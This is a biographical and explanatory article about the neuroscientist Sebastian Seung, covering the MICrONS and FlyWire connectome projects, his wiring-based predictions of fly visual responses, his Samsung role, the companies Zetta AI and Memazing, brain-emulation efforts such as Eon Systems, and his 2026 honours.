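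At Baylor, Andreas Tolias's team recorded the activity of about 75,900 neurons in a living mouse over 14 sessions of about 84 minutes each. The mouse's excitatory neurons carried a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires. The mouse ran on a treadmill with its head held still and watched ten-second clips, including scenes from *The Matrix* and *Mad Max: Fury Road*. Six of the clips appeared ten times in a session so the team could check whether a neuron responded to them consistently.

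To pick out individual cells in these recordings, the team used a constrained form of non-negative matrix factorization, the method Lee and Seung had made famous in 1999. In such an analysis, each column of V is one frame of the video, each column of W is the shape of one cell, and the matching row of H is that cell's brightness over time.

The Allen Institute then cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices. Staff worked in shifts to watch the cutting machine around the clock for 12 days, because losing several slices in a row could have broken the path of every neuron that crossed the gap. Five automated electron microscopes took about six months to image the slices and produced two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of data.

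Seung's team at Princeton finely aligned the images and segmented them. The result contained more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. To match the glowing cells in the living brain with the cells in the electron microscope images, researchers marked corresponding points in both sets of images by hand, and software calculated how to overlay the two sets.

Princeton overstated the result when it announced that Crick's exact wiring diagram was complete. Proofreaders had corrected only some of the neurons, and the recordings covered only excitatory neurons in some layers of the cortex. Still, nobody had combined recordings of activity with a map of wiring in the cortex on nearly this scale before.

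In one early result, Bae and colleagues report that "like-to-like" wiring, the tendency of neurons that respond to similar things to connect with each other, holds across layers and across visual areas. Earlier experiments had found it among small numbers of cells. The finding doesn't establish cause and effect. Neurons might respond alike because they are connected, or they might have strengthened their connections because they kept firing together. Tolias also cautioned that the connectome "is not necessarily the neural code".

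### Predicting what a neuron sees

By 2024 neuroscientists had used the fly map to sort all 40,000 or so neurons of an optic lobe into types, but they had recorded the visual responses of fewer than a fifth of the types that lie wholly within it. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024), which he wrote alone, Seung used the wiring to predict the responses of six types for which nobody had reported any. In earlier successes, physiologists had discovered what a circuit did before anyone explained it by its wiring. Predicting the function first is a harder test, because the theorist can't adjust the explanation to fit the answer.

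A fly's eye is a hexagonal grid of tiny units. For each point on the grid, the optic lobe has one neuron of a type called Tm1, which responds when light dims at roughly that point alone. Tm1 cells provide the strongest input to Dm3 cells, which come in three types. For each of 1,273 Dm3 cells, Seung mapped how many synapses it received from the Tm1 cell at every grid point. On these maps, the inputs formed narrow streaks, typically about four times as long as wide, and each type's streaks ran along a different one of the grid's three axes.

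Seung assumed that a Dm3 cell adds up its inputs. In the simplest version,

response = Σ nᵢ sᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of synapses from the Tm1 cell at point i, and sᵢ is how strongly that cell responds to the image. Suppose a Dm3 cell receives ten synapses from each of three Tm1 cells in a row. A narrow dark bar lying along the row activates all three, for a total of 30. A bar at right angles to the row activates only the middle one, for a total of 10. The cell should therefore respond best to edges or bars at one orientation. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had proposed a similar arrangement in 1962 to explain neurons in the visual cortex of cats.

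The Dm3 cells pass signals to three types of TmY cell, which also receive input from Tm1. The same method gave the TmY cells elongated receptive fields too. (A neuron's receptive field is the part of the scene that can make it respond.)

| Cell type | Predicted preferred orientation | Dm3 types that mainly inhibit it |
|---|---|---|
| Dm3v | Vertical | Dm3p and Dm3q |
| Dm3p | Along the grid's p diagonal | Dm3q and Dm3v |
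| Dm3q | Along the grid's q diagonal | Dm3p and Dm3v |
| TmY4 | Horizontal | Dm3v |
| TmY9q | Close to the q diagonal | Dm3p |
| TmY9q⊥ | At right angles to the q diagonal | Dm3q |

Chemical and genetic evidence suggests that Dm3 cells are inhibitory and TmY cells are excitatory. Each Dm3 type mainly inhibits cells that prefer other orientations, which should make the TmY cells more selective. Suppose a TmY4 cell receives an input of 30 from a horizontal bar and 10 from a vertical one, while Dm3v's response is 10 to the horizontal bar and 30 to the vertical one. Subtracting half of Dm3v's response from TmY4's input leaves 25 for the horizontal bar and less than zero for the vertical one, so the TmY4 cell responds only to the horizontal bar.

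TmY cells also excite others of their own type, including cells whose receptive fields lie farther along the same line. Seung predicted that this would help a fly see a faint or broken contour. A cell whose receptive field falls on a gap in a line receives little input from the eye, but its neighbours on either side could push it over its threshold.

The TmY cells connect to neurons that carry signals out of the optic lobe. One such type, LC15, receives input from all three TmY types, which suggests that it responds to a bar at any orientation, a response other laboratories had already recorded. Another, LC10e, receives input from the two TmY9 types, with one input area consistently to one side of the other. LC10e could detect corners or T-shaped junctions if it fires only when both inputs are active, but not if either is enough. Whether it needs both depends partly on its threshold, which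 cannot be determined from the wiring. Seung called the idea speculation because LC10e also receives other strong inputs whose effect on its responses is unclear.

Seung's contour prediction also depends on the assumption that direct input from Tm1 can make a cell fire, while input through an intermediate cell can only raise or lower a response already under way. The wiring does not show whether this is true. If excitation from neighbouring TmY cells can make a cell fire by itself, the cell's receptive field is longer than predicted, with no separate zone at each end where input only strengthens a response. Seung also noted that a synapse count is only a crude estimate of a connection's strength.

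Researchers have begun to test the predictions with recordings. *Connectomic Modeling of Orientation Selectivity in the Drosophila Optic Lobe*, a Princeton senior thesis from April 2026, describes a computer model of the circuit with connection strengths taken from FlyWire. All six cell types in the model preferred particular orientations, about 30 degrees apart. The responses of the model's Dm3 cells closely resembled those that Heng Wu, of the Clark Lab, had recorded in living flies. The evidence is second-hand and concerns only the Dm3 cells, but it supports Seung's central prediction.

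A broader experiment suggests which of the other predictions are most likely to be right. Currier and Clandinin (2025), in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, recorded 43 types of fly visual neuron and compared the results with predictions from wiring. The wiring predicted orientation preferences accurately but receptive field sizes surprisingly poorly. This lends some support to Seung's claims about orientation but raises doubts about his claims about contours, which require the receptive fields to end about where he placed them. However, *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation* reports that measured receptive fields in a fly navigation circuit matched the predicted ones in extent. Settling the question will require recordings from TmY cells, with bars placed inside and beyond their predicted receptive fields.

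### After image analysis

Seung's laboratory has since closed the image-analysis effort he began in 2006. The lab reports that it has handed this work to the company Zetta AI and now studies how brains function, develop and change with experience. Besides the memory project with Tank, its collaborations include work on more fly connectomes with Murthy, a patch of mouse retina with Thomas Euler, and mouse circuits for decision-making and learning from reward. In many of these projects, as in MICrONS, researchers record neural activity before they map the tissue.

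The laboratory also uses the fly map to study normalization, in which an inhibitory neuron pools the activity of many cells and suppresses those same cells according to the total. This keeps their responses within a useful range when the whole scene becomes brighter or higher in contrast. Seung's group has concluded from the wiring that many of the optic lobe's inhibitory cell types perform normalization, each in its own way.

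Another interest is finer imaging. Each point in the fly images measures 4 by 4 by 40 nanometres. Reducing the 40 to 4 would produce ten times as much data, and points of 2 nanometres on each side would produce 80 times as much. Finer images would show the machinery inside neurons across a whole brain, and perhaps the electrical synapses missing from the present map.

### The distance to a whole mouse brain

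By late 2026 the largest finished connectomes still came from flies. In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) announced a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, made with Janelia and other partners. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which is missing from the FlyWire map of a female brain. In the FlyWire map, 1,303 neurons that carry commands to the body are cut off at the neck. With the male map, researchers can follow such neurons to their targets in the same animal. Viren Jain, one of the announcement's two authors, had been a member of Seung's MIT laboratory and first author of its 2007 paper on convolutional networks.

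A mouse brain is roughly a thousand times larger than a fly's, and the MICrONS block is only about a thousandth of a mouse connectome. Seung's laboratory is part of a US National Institutes of Health project that aims to make mapping a whole mouse brain feasible. Estimates of the time and cost vary enormously. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that the work would take up to 17 years, with imaging costing $200 million to $300 million and proofreading $7 billion to $21 billion.

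Proofreading accounts for most of the cost because it depends on human labour. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as the FlyWire map. At FlyWire's rate of 33 person-years for 139,255 neurons, proofreading them all would take more than 16,000 person-years, and mouse neurons are generally much larger than fly neurons.

Schons argues that three recent advances could reduce the whole job to about five years and $100 million: swelling the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve its neurons, labelling each neuron with its own combination of colours, and automating most of the proofreading. Dorkenwald, who joined MIT in January 2026, estimated 10 to 15 years in the McGovern Institute's *All the connections* (2026). His estimate is safer, because nobody has yet used the cheaper methods together on anything close to a whole mouse brain. Like Schons, he expects people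 to be far too slow for the proofreading, and he plans to train software on the millions of corrections they have already made.

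## Samsung, start-ups and honours, 2018 to 2026

In June 2018, while his laboratory was mapping the fly and mouse brains, Seung took a senior job at Samsung Research, an arm of Samsung Electronics. He kept his professorship at Princeton. Daniel Lee, with whom he had developed non-negative matrix factorization, joined Samsung Research at the same time.

### Samsung Research

Samsung hired the two men to build up its fundamental AI research while it was opening AI centres in Korea, the United States, Britain, Canada and Russia (Samsung, 2018). Its announcement described Seung as a scientist who had made ideas from the brain work in machines, and two of the examples it gave dated from his MIT years.

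One was an electronic circuit modelled on the cerebral cortex, which Seung designed with Richard Hahnloser and others and which appeared on the cover of *Nature* in 2000. Its artificial neurons excite themselves and their neighbours, and inhibit one another through a shared inhibitory neuron. A version with only two neurons shows the main idea. If b₁ and b₂ are the inputs from outside, the activities settle where

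x₁ = [b₁ + 0.5x₁ − x₂]⁺ and x₂ = [b₂ + 0.5x₂ − x₁]⁺

with the superscript + again replacing negative values with zero. Let b₁ be 1 and b₂ be 0.8. Starting from rest, the first neuron pulls ahead and settles at 2, since 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The second then receives 0.8 − 2, which is negative, so it falls silent. Raising b₁ to 1.1 raises x₁ to 2.2. The circuit makes an all-or-nothing choice between the neurons, as a digital device would, but the winner's output still follows its input on a continuous scale.

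The other example was a small two-legged robot that Seung's graduate student Russ Tedrake built. It learned to walk in about 20 minutes by making small random changes to its control settings and favouring those that improved its gait.

Seung spent his first two years at Samsung as chief research scientist, advising on AI strategy and helping to set up and recruit for the AI centres. On 24 June 2020 the company made him president and head of Samsung Research. Kim, in *Samsung Electronics Appoints AI Expert Sebastian Seung as Head of 'Samsung Research'*, reports that he took charge of work on future technologies at 15 research and development centres and seven AI centres in 13 countries. Samsung's vice chairman, Lee Jae-yong, had promised in May to bring in more outsiders, and Kim calls Seung the first such recruit, although he had worked for the company for two years.

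In January 2021 Seung presented Samsung's press conference at CES, the consumer electronics trade show, where he introduced household robots and argued that AI would make home technology more personal.

It is hard to tell how much Seung changed Samsung's research. In *New Samsung Strengthens Synergy of '6G·AI'... Leading Communications and Driving AI*, Moon credits Seung's tenure with a world-record 1,271 AI patent filings between January 2020 and June 2021. But he became head almost six months into that period, and many of the filings must have come from research that began earlier.

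In December 2022 Samsung gave the post to Jeon Kyung-hoon, an expert in mobile communications who had led its 5G business. Seung remained a president and took charge of global research cooperation. According to Moon, Seung's job was to work with universities and research institutes abroad, mainly in North America, and to recruit scientists from them. Seung had been head for about two and a half years, although Moon says three.

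No public source gives the date Seung left Samsung. In April 2026 Fuller-Wright listed Samsung Research with Bell Labs among the places where Seung had worked, which suggests he had left by then.

### Zetta AI

Seung's laboratory had meanwhile turned its methods for analyzing brain images into a commercial service. Zetta AI, the company that took over this work, aligns images, traces neurons and proofreads the results for research groups. Thomas Macrina, who runs the company, earned his doctorate in Seung's laboratory during the MICrONS project.

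Princeton's accounts differ on whether Seung co-founded Zetta AI. The university's 2025 announcement of the MICrONS results says he and Macrina launched the company together. Both men have also declared financial interests in Zetta AI in their scientific papers, which establishes that they have a stake in it but not that Seung was a founder.

Macrina told Princeton University that researchers are now mapping the brains of species from mosquitoes to macaques and humans, and that every neuroscience experiment should in some way refer to a connectome. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but few laboratories could afford to build the software and train a team of proofreaders for a single experiment, so a shared service makes sense. Seung Lab expects Zetta AI to develop the AI needed to map a whole mouse brain.

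### Memazing

Seung's newest company, Memazing, starts with a finished map, which is where Zetta AI's work ends. The technology journalist Ashlee Vance broke the news of the start-up in December 2025 in *Connectome Pioneer Sebastian Seung Is Building A Digital Brain* (Vance, 2025). According to the description of Vance's podcast interview with Seung, *The Next Step Toward Understanding The Nature Of Intelligence* (Core Memory, 2025), Memazing plans to build digital brains from maps of animal brains and to use what it learns to create a new form of machine intelligence.

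A year later, Memazing does not appear to have announced any funding, staff or results. The difficulty of its task is easier to judge, because other scientists have already built a simple model of this kind. Software meant to reproduce how a particular brain works, built from measurements of it, is called a brain emulation. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fly brain that uses the FlyWire map. Each neuron in it has a voltage v, measured from its resting level, which leaks away unless other neurons keep it up:

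τ dv/dt = −v + input

Here τ is the neuron's time constant, like T in Seung's model of how the eyes keep still. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse and v returns to zero. The effect of a pulse from neuron j on neuron i depends on a weight,

wᵢⱼ = g × sⱼ × nᵢⱼ

where nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i on the map. The sign sⱼ is +1 if neuron j is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory, which software predicts from the appearance of its synapses. The last factor, g, is the strength of one synapse, and the model uses the same value throughout the brain.

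This crude method works better than one might expect. When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to begin feeding. They also used the model to predict which neurons would trigger feeding movements, then tested those predictions by using light to switch on the neurons in live flies. However, a feeding reflex is a favourable case because it runs from sense organ to muscle in relatively few steps, so errors have little chance to build up.

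### What the wiring leaves out

Synapses differ in strength, and a small error in estimating that strength can lead to a wrong prediction of whether a neuron fires. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 7 millivolts and 20 of its synapses are active together. If each adds 0.3 millivolts, the total is 6 and the neuron doesn't fire, but if each adds 0.4, the total is 8 and it does. Researchers can measure a connection's strength by recording from both neurons at once, but nobody can do this for every connection in a brain.

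Neurons also differ in how long they retain a signal. Suppose two pulses, each worth 5 millivolts, reach the same neuron 20 milliseconds apart. If τ is 5 milliseconds, only 2 per cent of the first pulse remains when the second arrives, so the voltage peaks at about 5.1 millivolts and the neuron doesn't fire. If τ is 50 milliseconds and the wiring is the same, 67 per cent remains, the voltage reaches about 8.4 millivolts, and the neuron fires. Seung met this problem in his work on the retina, where his explanation of motion detection depended on response times that other laboratories had measured. Shiu's equation also cannot represent the many neurons in a fly's visual system that signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of pulses. The model omits neuromodulators too, which Eve Marder had raised as an objection to Seung's book.

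An emulation with fixed weights cannot learn either. For that it needs rules that specify how activity changes each synapse, and an image of a dead brain does not show them. Seung proposed one such rule in 2003. Real synapses are unreliable, and often fail to release their chemical signal when a pulse arrives. Let p be the probability of release. In Seung's rule, each reward changes a synapse's tendency to release by an amount proportional to

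- 1 − p, upwards, if the synapse has just released
- p, downwards, if it has just failed

If p = 0.3, a synapse with no influence on the reward moves up by 0.7 in 30 per cent of cases and down by 0.3 in the other 70 per cent. These changes cancel (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.7 × 0.3), so on average the synapse does not change. If releasing makes reward more likely, more than 30 per cent of rewards follow a release, and the synapse becomes more reliable. Each synapse needs no information about the rest of the network, only a reward signal that reaches all synapses. Tedrake's robot learned by a related method.

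Seung called these "hedonistic" synapses, and they remain a hypothesis. Biologists have found several ways synapses change, but do not know which rules govern most of the synapses in any brain. This matters for uploading because two emulations with the same weights and different learning rules would behave identically at first, then diverge with experience. An emulation with no learning rule might keep a person's old memories but could not form lasting new ones.

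Recordings of living neurons can supply part of what is missing, because a modeller can adjust the unknown numbers until the model's activity matches the animal's. The MICrONS team used its recordings to train "digital twins", models that predict how a mouse's neurons will respond to new videos. But many different circuits can produce the same activity, as Seung's line attractor had already shown, so a good match does not prove that the model works as the brain does. The most convincing test is to silence or activate the same neurons in the model and the animal and see whether both respond the same way.

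### A fly in a simulated body

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly performing several behaviours. Its emulation of the fly's brain, built from the existing map, has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and controls a virtual body in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The company overstated the result. Nemitz (2026), in *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation*, quotes its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross as calling the simulated brain "a real copy" of a biological one.

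The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that Eon's brain model comes from Shiu's 2024 paper. Eon published code for that model but had not released the new part, which connects the brain to the body. The omission is serious because the FlyWire map lacks the nerve cord, which turns the brain's commands into leg movements. Eon's system must include some substitute for the nerve cord, and if engineers wrote it, they may have supplied much of what looks lifelike in the video. Eon could settle the matter by scrambling the brain's connections and running the simulation again. If the fly still walked and groomed normally, the wiring would account for little of its behaviour.

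"A real copy" is therefore too strong a description. Eon gave a body to a published model that predicts some reflexes well. This is a useful step because a brain's output changes what its senses receive next. Later attempts can use better maps. Mercer Times' *Murthy and Seung awarded Wiley Prize for breakthroughs in mapping neural circuits* lists a map of a fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord, among the pair's recent work.

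According to The Decoder, Eon also plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Mapping a mouse brain would take about five years even by optimistic estimates, so Eon would have to finish its emulation before a complete map existed.

### Seung on AI and minds

According to Core Memory, work like Memazing's might lead to AI that uses less energy, AI better aligned with human intelligence, and progress towards emulating human brains and "perhaps, one day, making minds uploadable". The wording is the host's, and Seung may have put the case more cautiously.

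Brains use very little power, but a program that imitates one on ordinary chips does not share this efficiency. To save energy, Memazing would have to discover what makes the brain efficient and build it into new software or hardware. Alignment raises a similar difficulty. A faithful copy of a fly or mouse brain would have that animal's drives, which are no closer to human aims than those of a chatbot trained on human writing. An emulated person would at least start with human values, though people often misuse power too. The better hope is probably that animal brains will reveal how a nervous system keeps its goals stable while it learns, but nobody has yet learned this from a connectome.

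When the MICrONS results appeared in April 2025, Seung told Princeton University that the work was "opening the door to a new era of realistic brain simulations". He said people would next ask whether anyone could simulate a human brain, and then whether a faithful simulation would be conscious. When asked for his own answer, he laughed and said he had no special authority on the question. He replies "Well, how do you know you're not a simulation?" to people who doubt that a simulation could be conscious.

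Seung's question is a good retort, but it will not move a determined sceptic. Someone who admits that they might be a simulation, and who is certain of being conscious, must accept that a simulation could be conscious. But a sceptic can reverse the reasoning and say that, since they are conscious and simulations are not, they are not a simulation. The question shows that the sceptic has assumed the point in dispute, but it gives no independent reason to think that an emulation would feel anything. In *Connectome* he had distinguished an upload that convinces its friends from one that feels itself to be the same person, and an outsider can check only the first.

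Seung speaks more confidently about the connection between AI and brain mapping. He told Mercer Times that he had taken part in two scientific revolutions, deep learning and connectomics, and that the two "are now intertwined". His career partly supports this, since convolutional networks made the large maps possible. Memazing has yet to show that connectomes can improve AI. Seung appears to have taken no public position on AI regulation or on the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe.

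### Honours and present posts

Early in his career Seung received Sloan and Packard fellowships and a McKnight Scholar Award, all of which support promising young scientists. In 2008 he won the Ho-Am Prize in Engineering, a Korean award that a Samsung chairman had established in memory of the company's founder. His work on connectomics had barely begun, so the prize probably recognized his theories and algorithms. By 2018 he was an external member of the Max Planck Society, the German research organization where Winfried Denk had built his microscope.

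Seung received three major honours in 2026. One was the National Academy of Sciences' Pradel Research Award, which provides $50,000 for neuroscience research at an institution of the winner's choice. The academy cited non-negative matrix factorization, his attractor theory of short-term memory, automated image analysis, and the online communities of EyeWire and FlyWire. It credited him with turning connectomics "from a concept into a powerful field of discovery". Seung thanked the past and present members of his laboratory in Princeton University's *Crockett, Seung, win major prizes from National Academy of Sciences*.

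Seung shared the Wiley Prize in Biomedical Sciences with Mala Murthy, John White and Gerald Rubin for reconstructing and interpreting connectomes. White had mapped the worm's nervous system with Sydney Brenner, and Rubin had led Janelia's effort to map a fly brain, which competed with FlyWire. Seung told Mercer Times that connectomics had been "quite controversial" at first and that the prize suggested it was becoming mainstream.

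The National Academy of Sciences elected Seung at the end of April. According to Fuller-Wright, the academy chose 120 new members that year for distinguished and continuing achievement in original research. Eight were from Princeton, the university's largest group in at least a century.

As of December 2026, Seung is the Anthony B. Evnin '62 Professor in Neuroscience at Princeton and a professor of computer science. Princeton Engineering also lists him as co-director of the university's Program in Neuroscience.
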